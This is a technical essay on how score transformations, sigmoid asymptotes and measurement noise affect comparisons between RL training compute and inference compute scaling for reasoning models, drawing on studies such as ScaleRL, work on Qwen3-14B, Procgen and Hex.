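When errors are rare, e^(-LT) is close to 1 - LT, so the error rate on whole questions is about LT. This approximation is good at 90 percent accuracy, where LT is 0.105 and the true error rate is 0.100, but poor at 50 percent, where LT is 0.69 and the true error rate is 0.50. When it holds, the log-error value is approximately α·ln C - ln(A·T), a straight line in ln C. The two laws therefore agree near the top of a test, where the Gompertz curve becomes a power law in the error rate. Using exponents from earlier work on pre-training, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more training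 compute.

Some support for the power-law premise comes from an unusual kind of model, which reasons by generating a sequence of images. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), its median error per step on text tasks fell from 0.174 to 0.064 as the model grew from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters. A power law fitted to those sizes predicted a 458-million-parameter model's error to within 2 percent on text tasks and 8 percent on a curve-tracing task. The experiment varied model size, not RL compute, and a power law in the error per step doesn't show that errors at different steps are independent.

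The assumption that token errors are independent is the weakest part of the derivation, and Fogelson and colleagues present it as an idealisation. A reasoning model can correct an earlier step, so one bad token need not make the answer wrong. Many tokens also have acceptable alternatives. If errors tend to cluster on questions that are hard for the model, accuracy is higher than the formula implies for the same average error rate per token.

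The formula also implies that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a larger T gives an answer more chances to go wrong. But o1's accuracy rose as it used more inference compute. The derivation can therefore support the log-accuracy law for training, but not for the length of a chain of thought. Even for training, it relies on a link between loss and compute that researchers established for pre-training, whereas RL rewards correct final answers and does not directly reduce the loss on text.

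If every question were equally hard, and the model solved it with probability q on each attempt, the chance of failing k times in a row would be (1-q)^k. The log-error value would rise in proportion to k, not to its logarithm. The power laws that researchers observe with repeated attempts seem to depend on a test's mixture of easy and hard questions, as Fogelson and colleagues note, so a law that holds on one test may not hold on another.

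### Sigmoid fits and close rivals

Logits have a longer history in this field than the Gompertz curve. Fogelson and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. Owen fitted logistic sigmoids to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of questions, as a function of training compute. Ruan and colleagues converted scores on many tests to logits, extracted their main shared component and found that it correlated with the logarithm of compute. Both results are consistent with the assumption that each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But a Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, and scores from different models may be too scattered to distinguish it from a logistic curve.

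*EdgeBench* (2026) compares the candidates directly, using AI agents that keep working at a task and receive feedback. Five models each attempted 134 tasks in 12-hour runs, and some continued for 28 or 72 hours. The researchers fitted several curves to each model's average score over time and pooled the fitting errors. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of working time, which is closer to inference compute than to training compute.

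| Curve | Typical error of the fit (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Logistic, straight in logits | 0.390 |
| Probit | 0.398 |
| Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in score | 0.717 |

The Weibull curve is another S-curve, with the roles of success and failure swapped relative to the Gompertz. The straight line fits clearly worst, partly because it has two constants while the others have three, including the level at which they flatten. The gap between the best and worst S-curves is only 0.014 points, so even smooth averages over 134 tasks show that the curve bends but hardly distinguish one S-curve from another.

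The researchers prefer the logistic curve because they can derive it. They picture a task as a network of small achievements, where unlocking one makes its neighbours easier to unlock. If the network is well mixed, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1-x), where x is the share unlocked so far. Progress is therefore slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when there is little left to unlock. They also assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required, which makes the logarithm of time the natural horizontal axis. Under these assumptions, the logit of x rises in a straight line against the logarithm of time.

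This explanation is reasonable for long projects but less convincing for an exam, where solving one question doesn't help with the next. *EdgeBench* also says the law should fail under some conditions, such as when tasks have strong bottlenecks or midpoints that are too far apart.

Theory doesn't settle the shape of the curve for RL either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) model RL as a process that changes how often a language model uses each of its reasoning strategies. From this theory they derive both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, each as an approximation over a limited range. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, with and without programming problems, and found that how well such curves predicted later training varied with the training data and the test.

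Short training runs make the choice of transform even harder. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) considered a sigmoid for RL but could not determine where it levelled off with the compute available, so it fitted a simpler law to the part before the plateau. The o1 charts have too few points to show which transform is correct, so it is sensible to check whether a conclusion holds under several.

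### Noise near the ceiling

Every transform that removes the ceiling also magnifies small errors in scores near 100 percent. The extreme case is a perfect score, which has an infinite logit. On a test with 30 questions, a model with a 95 percent chance of answering each one correctly would get a perfect score about one time in five.

The usual correction adds half a success and half a failure before calculating the odds. With 30 correct answers out of 30, the odds become 30.5 to 0.5, and the logit is 4.11, the same as for an accuracy of 98.4 percent. With 120 out of 120, the corrected logit is 5.48. A perfect score therefore gives a rough lower limit on the model's ability, and its corrected logit depends mostly on the number of attempts.

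One more correct answer raises the corrected logit much more near a perfect score than near 50%. Going from 15 to 16 correct answers out of 30 adds 0.13, while going from 29 to 30 adds 1.13. Where possible, it is better to average the accuracy over repeated attempts before converting it, because a single perfect attempt would otherwise dominate the result.

With n independent answers, the standard sampling error of accuracy p is √(p(1-p)/n). The slope of the logit at p is 1/(p(1-p)), so dividing this error by p(1-p) converts it to logits and gives 1/√(n·p(1-p)).

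| Accuracy, with 30 answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 0.84 |

As scores approach 100 percent, they look more precise in percentage points but become less precise in logits. At 95 percent accuracy, a model makes only one or two errors in 30 answers, so one error more or less changes the logit estimate a great deal. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 79 to 99 percent. The formula for this interval is only rough at this accuracy and stops being useful at higher accuracies.

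An ordinary line fit weights all points equally, so the least reliable logits can tilt the whole line if they are at one end of it. A better fit weights each point by n·p(1-p), which gives a score of 95 percent about a fifth of the weight of a score of 50 percent. The problem is worse on the log-error scale than on the logit scale. Between 50 and 95 percent accuracy, the standard error more than quadruples on the log-error scale but grows by only about 70 percent on the probit scale.

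*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise that these figures combine. One comes from the choice of questions, because another year's exam might have suited the model better. The other comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently on each attempt. The two variances add up to the total variance.

GPT-5 scored 69 percent on the four hardest questions of the 2025 AIME and 99 percent on the rest, which is enough to estimate both sources of error. If the questions within each group are equally hard, one attempt at the exam has a standard error of 3.5 points from variation between attempts and 1.9 points from the choice of questions. Together these give the 4.0 points in the table, or 0.84 logits. Averaging over 64 attempts would cut the error from variation between attempts to 0.4 points, but the error from the choice of questions would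 stay at 1.9 points, or 0.4 logits at GPT-5's overall accuracy. Questions within a group surely differ in difficulty too, so 1.9 points is probably an underestimate.

Much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels when both curves use the same test. For two scores A and B, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) - 2·Cov(A, B). The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores, and their difference changes much less.

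Wang measured the effect across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models. If each model gets one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, two models near 50 percent must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the results problem by problem and averaging over attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise between attempts.

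Many attempts at the same questions can therefore give fairly precise scaling slopes for that set of questions. The error cancels less completely between distant points on a curve. Wang's results are for pairs of models with similar scores, which tend to solve the same questions. At 20 percent accuracy, the score depends mostly on whether the model can solve the easier problems, and at 90 percent on whether it can solve the hardest. A test with too few hard problems could therefore raise the upper end of a curve without changing the lower end. If the RL and inference curves cover different accuracy ranges, some of that error remains in the ratio of their slopes.

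### Correcting for guesses

Low scores on multiple-choice tests overstate ability because some correct answers come from guessing. The standard correction is p' = (p-g)/(1-g), where p is the measured accuracy and g is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options, a score of 25 percent becomes 0, 40 percent becomes 20 percent, and 100 percent stays the same.

Skipping the correction for guessing makes slopes in logits too shallow. On a test with four options, a rise from 40 to 85 percent is 2.1 logits before the correction, but the corrected rise, from 20 to 80 percent, is 2.8. Slopes in log accuracy are also too shallow without the correction. Slopes on the log-error scale are unaffected, because the corrected error rate is (1-p)/(1-g), where p is accuracy and g is the score expected from guessing, so the correction shifts every point by the same amount. When faulty questions put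 a test's ceiling below 100 percent, dividing scores by that ceiling shifts log accuracy by a constant but changes slopes on the logit and log-error scales.

The guessing score can differ from one divided by the number of options. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, and got 29 percent on ARC-Easy, a science test whose questions mostly have four options. When fitting their law, they also left out models that scored within 5 points of chance. When the correction removes most of a score, the remainder is largely luck and its logarithm can be very inaccurate. The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, but it may rule out one or two options and choose among the rest.

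Correcting for guessing makes little difference on AIME, where a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The correction changes the logit of a 20 percent score by only 0.005. Even if educated guesses succeeded ten times as often, the change would be about 0.05.

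## Sigmoidal fits and where a training run levels off

Using the ordinary logit means assuming that a method's accuracy approaches 100 percent as compute grows. This limit is the test ceiling, which depends only on the questions and the answer key. But a given model and training method may level off far below the ceiling, at a level called the asymptote, and the ordinary logit then misrepresents the run.

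Suppose a run starts from zero and levels off at 65 percent, and each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies by 9 the ratio of the gain made to the gain remaining. In the table, compute is 1 when the run has made half its total gain.

| Compute | Score | Logit | Log of gain made over gain to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5% | -2.67 | -2.20 |
| 1 | 32.5% | -0.73 | 0 |
| 10 | 58.5% | 0.34 | 2.20 |
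| 100 | 64.2% | 0.58 | 4.39 |

The last column rises by the same amount at every step, while the gains in logits shrink from 1.94 to 1.07 and then 0.24. A forecaster who extended a straight line in logits from the first two rows would expect 77 and then 96 percent. Someone who had only the last two rows would measure an eighth of the initial slope and might conclude that the method scales badly.

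### A logit between a run's own limits

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimated asymptotes directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) for RL, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of these 16 times every 100 steps. The pass rate is the average share of correct attempts. After comparing many variations in method, they combined the best into a recipe named ScaleRL. Epoch AI's objection that a newer recipe can have twice the slope of an older one comes from this study.

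The researchers described each run with a sigmoid:

R = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, R0 is the curve's starting pass rate, and A is the asymptote. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

The formula becomes a straight line after some rearrangement. The gain so far is R - R0. The gain still to come is

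A - R = (A - R0)·(Cmid/C)^B / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Dividing the first by the second cancels everything except the ratio of compute to Cmid:

(R - R0)/(A - R) = (C/Cmid)^B

ln[(R - R0)/(A - R)] = B·ln(C/Cmid)

The left-hand side is a logit measured between the run's own limits, R0 and A, instead of between 0 and 100 percent. If R0 is 0 and A is 1, it is the ordinary logit, a special case that Rahman (2026) derives in *Notes on Reward Scaling Laws*. B is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Multiplying B by 2.303 gives the slope per tenfold increase in compute, so the 1.386 logits from Ord's reading of the o1 inference chart correspond to a B of 0.60.

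Khatri and colleagues used the straight-line form to compare versions of ScaleRL that levelled off at nearly the same pass rate. They set A to the average across versions, refitted the curves and compared the slopes. The slope B was 2.01 for the full recipe. Replacing its loss function, the quantity training minimises, with an older one lowered B to 1.77. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain multiplies (R - R0)/(A - R) by 81, which takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. That is about 9 times as much for the full recipe and 12 times as much for the version with the older loss.

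This comparison works because the versions had nearly the same asymptote. The slope in points depends on the total gain, A - R0, as well as on B. It equals (A - R0)·B·q(1-q) per unit of ln C, where q is the share of that gain already made. In two runs by Cheng and colleagues, the model trained only on mathematics had a B of 1.71 on the 2025 AIME, and the one also trained on programming had a B of 0.96. A straight line fitted to the same scores was still steeper for the second model, at 4.7 points per unit of ln C against 3.8. Both started at 14 percent, but the fitted asymptote was 36 percent for the second and 26 percent for the first.

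### Choosing the curve and fitting it

Studies of pre-training usually fit a power law. For a score that levels off, the power law takes the form R = A - D/C^B, where D is another constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this form on their longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 65 percent.

| Part of the run used for the fit | Asymptote from the power law | Asymptote from the sigmoid |
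|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100% | 64.5% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 74% | 64.5% |

The power law found the right level only when the researchers fitted it to late training alone, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. By then the two formulas are almost the same. When (Cmid/C)^B is small, 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is close to 1 - (Cmid/C)^B, and the sigmoid becomes

R ≈ A - (A - R0)·Cmid^B/C^B

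which is the power law with D = (A - R0)·Cmid^B. Earlier in training the shapes differ. Against the logarithm of compute, a power law of this kind bends downwards from the start, whereas a sigmoid first gets steeper. Cmid for this run was about 10,900 GPU-hours, so both fitting ranges in the table include a stretch where the power law has the wrong shape. It probably accommodates the steep climb by flattening too slowly afterwards, which pushes its asymptote up.

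Because fitting A, B and Cmid all at once proved difficult, the researchers tried every value of A from 45 to 80 percent in half-point steps, combined with 100 values of Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared errors. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbs quickly then and follows the curve less well. Leaving out this early part made little difference on the longest run, where a fit to all 100,000 GPU-hours put the asymptote at 65.5 percent.

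To measure how much the result varies by chance, they did the same ScaleRL run three times. Their estimates of A varied by at most 1.5 points either way, and they set the margin of error at 2 points. Three runs of a single recipe are weak evidence for that margin, and a less stable recipe could easily vary more.

The researchers stress that fits to the first half of a run predicted the second half closely. This is an easier test than it sounds, because little of the gain was left to predict. According to the fitted constants, the longest run had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute took it to 98 percent, which adds at most 3 points to the score. The shorter ScaleRL runs, fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000, went from about 90 to 97 percent of their total gain. The results are good evidence that a sigmoid can find the final level once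 a run has started to flatten. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts made before the halfway point.

The margin of error on A also makes the straight-line form less reliable near the top of a run. If the estimated asymptote is 64.5 percent, an error of 2 points in A changes the transformed value of a 45 percent score by about 0.1. At 60 percent, the change is between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the direction of the error. At 63 percent, the transformed value might not exist, because the lower estimate of A, 62.5 percent, is below the score. Ordinary logits magnify noise in the same way near 100 percent, but here the ceiling is also an estimate.

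### What moves the asymptote

The formula applies to one model and one set of training data, and Khatri and colleagues found that seemingly minor details of the training method can change where the curve levels off. In one early comparison, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the asymptote from 52 to 61 percent. Rounding had caused small mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. Someone who had seen only the less precise run might have taken 52 percent for the limit of what RL could teach this model. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

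A curve can also flatten or fall at the end because training broke down rather than because the run reached its asymptote. The researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of the model's answers were running past the length limit.

Larger changes had larger effects. With the same recipe, Llama 4 Scout, a much bigger model, had an asymptote of 71 percent and needed a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the smaller model. Raising the number of answers per training step from 512 to 2,048 lifted the asymptote from 60.5 to 64.5 percent. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests early, even while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so an asymptote measured on one test may not apply to another.

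The most relevant case for reasoning models is the length of the answers. One run allowed the model about 14,000 tokens per answer and another allowed 32,000. The fitted constants were:

| Length limit | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |

The run with longer answers took more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its plateau, but it leveled off at a higher pass rate. The next table uses these constants and an assumed starting pass rate of 30 percent for both runs.

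| GPU-hours | 14,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 32% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 42% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 35,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, a developer would reasonably prefer the shorter limit. Between 8,000 and 35,000 GPU-hours, however, the run with the shorter limit gains only 3 points, while the other gains 19. The curves would cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours with an assumed starting value of 40 percent, or 50,000 with one of zero. The 3.5-point difference between the asymptotes is larger than the margin of error, though each estimate comes from one run.

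B is almost identical in the two runs, so even after a correct transform, comparing slopes alone would make them look equal and hide the slow start and the higher finish. The researchers recommend choosing methods by their asymptote first and their efficiency second. That makes sense for a company planning a very long run, but a company with only 10,000 GPU-hours should put efficiency first.

These numbers also make OpenAI's training charts look unusual. The mathematics runs in the study's main table have a B between 1.6 and 2.4, which means that a run makes the middle four-fifths of its total gain while compute grows by a factor of only 6 to 15. The chart for o1 and o3 climbs across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Perhaps RL at OpenAI's scale has a much smaller B. Or the chart may join training phases with different settings, such as longer answers and bigger batches, each with a higher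 asymptote than the last. The long shallow line would then combine several steeper curves, and its slope would partly measure how fast OpenAI improved its methods. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show which explanation is right.

### Lines that may or may not bend

Since then, companies have mostly described their RL curves as straight lines against the logarithm of training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in accuracy on the training problems, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16 attempts. On held-out problems, it describes the improvement only as smooth and predictable. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also reports log-linear improvement over thousands of steps, and its charts include the 2025 AIME.

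Meta measured training in steps rather than compute. It penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then shortened its reasoning sharply, then lengthened it again. The compute needed for each step must therefore have changed during training, so a trend that is linear in steps could be nonlinear in compute.

Microsoft's finished model scored 97.0 percent on AIME, so the trend line must also flatten soon. At the slope Ord read from the o1 and o3 chart, 15.5 points per order of magnitude of compute, a straight line would pass 100 percent with only 1.6 times as much compute.

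A straight line and a sigmoid can be hard to tell apart while training is under way, as Cheng and colleagues found when they fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B. On the 2024 AIME, the sigmoid explained 98.1 percent of the variation for the model trained only on mathematics, and the line explained 98.2 percent. For the model also trained on programming, the sigmoid explained 98.7 percent and the line 98.1 percent.

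The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The mathematics-only run's scores stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run's scores curved away from the line, and the sigmoid predicted them better on AIME, MATH-500 and a planning test, as well as on average. Forecasts for mathematics were generally more reliable than those for programming and planning. The two runs used the same base model and almost the same training problems, with about 5,000 programming problems added to 48,000 in mathematics, so the base model alone doesn't determine which curve fits better.

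Even with this extension, the two forms differed only slightly. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted line gives a 2024 AIME score of about 38 percent after a doubling of compute, and the fitted sigmoid gives about 35 percent, a difference of about one question in 30.

The fitted asymptotes were much less stable than the curves. On MATH-500, the estimate for the mathematics-only run reached 100 percent, the highest value the fit allowed. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the mixed run scored 36.7 percent at step 200. Its fitted asymptote was 48.5 percent with GPU-hours on the horizontal axis and 38.0 percent with training steps. The model would have about 12 points left to gain according to the first fit and about 1 according to the second. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run ceilings.

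This follows from the formula, which reduces to R - R0 ≈ (A - R0)·(C/Cmid)^B well before Cmid. Doubling A - R0 and multiplying Cmid by 2^(1/B) leaves this expression unchanged, so early scores can determine B but not A. Around Cmid, the curve is nearly straight, and the data determine little more than a slope and a position, which isn't enough to recover all of R0, A, B and Cmid. Only the bend at the top determines A. By then most of the gain has occurred, and small errors can greatly change the estimate of B.

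The RL line for o1 has the same problem. Ord read it as rising from 33 to 66 percent with 100 times more compute. The table shows three curves that pass through those two points.

| RL compute | Straight line | Sigmoid from 0 to 100% | Sigmoid from 20 to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 3.2 | 41.3% | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 49.5% | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| 32 | 57.8% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
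| 100 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 88.4% | 78.5% |

Within the range of the chart, the curves never differ by more than a percentage point, which is too little to read off a published figure with a handful of dots. Beyond that range they differ by up to 20 points. The chart therefore fits Ord's assumption that the line continues and a run that would never have reached 80 percent equally well. The later chart, where o3 reaches 88 percent, rules out a limit of 80 percent for OpenAI's methods in general, but not for o1, because o3 is a different model.

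A partial curve still gives a fair estimate of the gain per order of magnitude over the range it covers, and it can be used to compare two methods at any score both have reached. Predicting what 10,000 times more RL compute would achieve requires an assumption about the asymptote, which can't be determined from the o1 chart.

### RL and the plateau of inference scaling

Inference curves also have asymptotes. Responding to Ord, a LessWrong commenter argued that RL raises these asymptotes, which a comparison of slopes does not show. The commenter considered this the main reason to do RL, since tasks that an existing model can manage by thinking longer don't require more RL.

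The commenter offered Grok 4 as a test case. It probably used at least 10,000 times more RL compute than an early version of the model. By Ord's exchange rate, that early version should match the finished Grok 4 if given 100 times more inference compute. The commenter asked whether Ord would really predict this, clearly doubting it.

Comparing slopes can understate the effect of a lower ceiling. Suppose an early model's accuracy levels off at 70 percent as inference compute grows, and a later model's at 90. Both curves start from zero, with a B of 1 and the same Cmid. Their slopes at the midpoint differ by less than a third, but to reach a score of s percent, the early model needs (90-s)/(70-s) times as much inference compute as the later one. This is 1.6 times at 35 percent, 3 times at 60 and 11 times at 68. The early model cannot reach 70 percent or above with any amount of compute.

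Ord accepted much of this, but replied that the company must then pay for the longer answers, a cost that rises with the number of users and how much each one uses the model. The commenter answered that models that could do longer, harder tasks would be worth much more to users. Ord doubted that prices could rise far enough. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and few could pay 1,000 dollars a day for a model that used 1,000 times more inference compute.

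By the end, the argument was mostly about prices. The reply reasonably defends Ord's economic conclusion that RL gains bring rising costs per use, but it does not defend his exchange rate between inference and RL. "100 times more inference is worth 10,000 times more RL" can hold only for scores that the less-trained model can reach. Ord's essay does say that some inference curves flatten below 80 percent, but the ratio does not account for this. Epoch AI agrees with the commenter that RL has made possible tasks that no amount of inference compute could achieve before.

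How often RL raises the plateau is an empirical question. Cheng and colleagues addressed one version of it by giving Qwen3-14B up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. BoxNet is a set of planning puzzles about moving boxes to their targets.

| Test | Attempts | Before RL | RL on mathematics | RL on mathematics and programming |
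|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| BoxNet | 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| BoxNet | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

BoxNet fits the commenter's argument well. After RL on mathematics, the model solved as many puzzles in 64 attempts as the base model did in 1,024, and it went well past that level with more attempts. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, is an even clearer example, since it failed one BoxNet puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it 749 times afterwards.

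The evidence from AIME is mixed. RL greatly improved single-attempt scores on both exams, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved more of the 2024 problems than either trained version. The differences at 1,024 attempts are small enough that chance could easily explain them. For the mathematics-only model, each exam's result changed by two questions, and three of those four questions depended on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

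The experiment is also a limited test of Ord's comparison because it covers only 200 steps of training and scales up the number of separate attempts, whereas the o1 chart's inference axis may reflect longer reasoning within each attempt. A model that has learned to check its work over tens of thousands of tokens could widen its lead over its base model in ways that repeated short attempts would not reveal. On AIME, at least for this model, RL's large gain in first-attempt accuracy came mostly from problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

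## Comparing compute at equal scores

We can compare two kinds of compute without choosing a transform for the scores. For each kind, we measure how many times more compute a model needs to get from one score to a higher one, using the same two scores for both. The scores only mark the start and finish, so the result is a multiple of compute rather than a number of points.

### Why the scale drops out

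Let f(C) be the accuracy a model reaches with C units of RL compute, and suppose f always rises with C. Reaching accuracy p takes f⁻¹(p) units, where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f. Moving from p to a higher accuracy q therefore multiplies the required compute by f⁻¹(q)/f⁻¹(p).

Now apply a monotone transform T, such as the logit, to every score. The curve becomes T(f(C)) and the upper target becomes T(q). To reach it, C must satisfy

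T(f(C)) = T(q)

T maps different scores to different values, so f(C) must equal q, and C is f⁻¹(q) as before. The same holds for p, so the multiple doesn't change. The same argument applies to inference compute.

Here is an invented example, with logits in brackets.

| Compute | Accuracy as inference compute grows | Accuracy as RL compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% (-0.85) | 30% (-0.85) |
| 10 | 60% (0.41) | 45% (-0.20) |
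| 100 | 90% (2.20) | 60% (0.41) |

Going from 30 to 60 percent takes 10 times more inference compute or 100 times more RL compute. Converting the scores to logits (-0.85 and 0.41) doesn't change these multiples, but the choice of scale does affect how the slopes of the full curves compare. The inference curve's slope is 2.0 times the RL curve's in percent, 2.4 times in logits and 3.5 times on the log-error scale. The ratio varies because the inference curve also covers the stretch from 60 to 90 percent, and the size of that stretch relative to the first depends on the scale.

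The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the score transformation T if both slopes are measured between the same two scores, p and q. Each slope is then T(q) - T(p) divided by the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed to go from p to q, so T(q) - T(p) cancels in the ratio. The ratio may still vary with the choice of p and q, but that variation is a real difference between the methods.

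Comparing compute at equal scores requires data in which both curves reach both scores. The RL curve in the table stops at 60 percent, so it can't show how much compute a move from 60 to 90 percent would take. Extending it as a straight line in percent gives 100 times more compute, while a straight line in logits gives more than 700 times, so the result again depends on the choice of scale. Ord's headline figure has this problem. It is for a move from 20 to 80 percent, but the RL line for o1 covers only 33 to 66 percent, and Ord extended it in percent.

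The questions must also be the same, since 50 percent on one exam may require more ability than 50 percent on another. The launch chart for o3 uses a different version of AIME from the o1 charts, so comparing its RL line with o1's inference line doesn't meet this condition, even where the scores overlap.

T must also apply to the score for the whole test, not to each question separately. Suppose one model solves each of two questions 60 percent of the time, and another solves one question 99.9 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60 percent against 55, but the second has the higher average logit, 2.35 against 0.41. Averaging logits across questions can therefore change the order of the models, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also doesn't apply to changes in the horizontal axis, because counting training steps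 instead of compute, or dollars instead of tokens, can change the result.

### Intrinsic performance

Before reasoning models existed, researchers compared compute at equal scores in video games, because game scores have no natural scale. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A chart of points against compute therefore has bumps that reflect the game's scoring.

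Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, solved this by using compute as the score. They trained a family of models of many sizes in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in that family to the same average game score. If training a model in the family to average 15 points takes at least 1,000 units of compute, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 1,000, however much compute its own training used.

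They tested the idea on three games from a collection called Procgen, each in an easy and a hard mode, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, after an initial period of training, intrinsic performance I roughly followed a power law:

I^(-β) = (Nc/N)^(αN) + (Ec/E)^(αE)

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent has played, and the other symbols are positive constants. With unlimited play, only the first term remains and performance grows as a power of model size. With an unlimited model, performance grows as a power of the amount of play. The best model size for a given compute budget therefore also grows as a power of the budget. That exponent was about 0.40 to 0.65 for the Procgen games and about 0.76 for Dota 2. The researchers warn against relying on the exact values, partly because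 they took snapshots from single long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget.

The fitting method uses this invariance. The researchers fitted the constants of the power law together with a transform of the game score, which could be any function that never decreases, rather than choosing the transform themselves. The results probably still depend somewhat on the score's scale, because the researchers averaged scores over repeated runs and smoothed the curves before fitting.

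The best intrinsic performance available for a given amount of compute equals that amount by definition, so intrinsic performance cannot show whether returns to compute are shrinking. It also cannot forecast scores that no model has reached. To forecast those, Hilton and colleagues looked for "natural performance metrics", ordinary scores that happen to follow the same power law.

They found that in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to I^(-0.40) in easy mode and I^(-0.48) in hard mode. Ten times more compute therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5 in easy mode and 3 in hard mode. This is direct evidence from RL training of the power law that makes the logit of the success rate a straight line against log compute. But the fit left out the early data, where agents succeeded less than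 two-thirds of the time, and at higher success rates the logit and log-error scales are hard to tell apart.

Procgen's difficulty mode had no obvious effect on the exponents. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when an agent can get a nearly perfect score with little compute, even if the last few points take much more. In that sense, a game's difficulty depends partly on how its scoring distributes points across levels of ability.

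### Training against search in Hex

In Hex, an agent can also use more compute during play, which makes the game a closer parallel to reasoning models. Jones trained about 200 networks of varying width and depth, for varying lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Every agent played 1,024 matches against each of the others. Jones used the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

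During training, the agents explored a tree of 64 positions before each move. Jones then had some of the 9×9 snapshots play with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as search grew, so any slope would have depended on where Jones measured it. Jones instead drew lines through the combinations of training and search compute that gave the same rating. These lines were roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and they showed that 10 times more training compute made up for 15 times less search compute, until the tree was down to one position. This ratio is close to MIRI's figure for language models on GPQA Diamond.

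Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training, and was surprised that compute in one could so easily replace compute in the other. Jones's explanation is that search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it across all positions.

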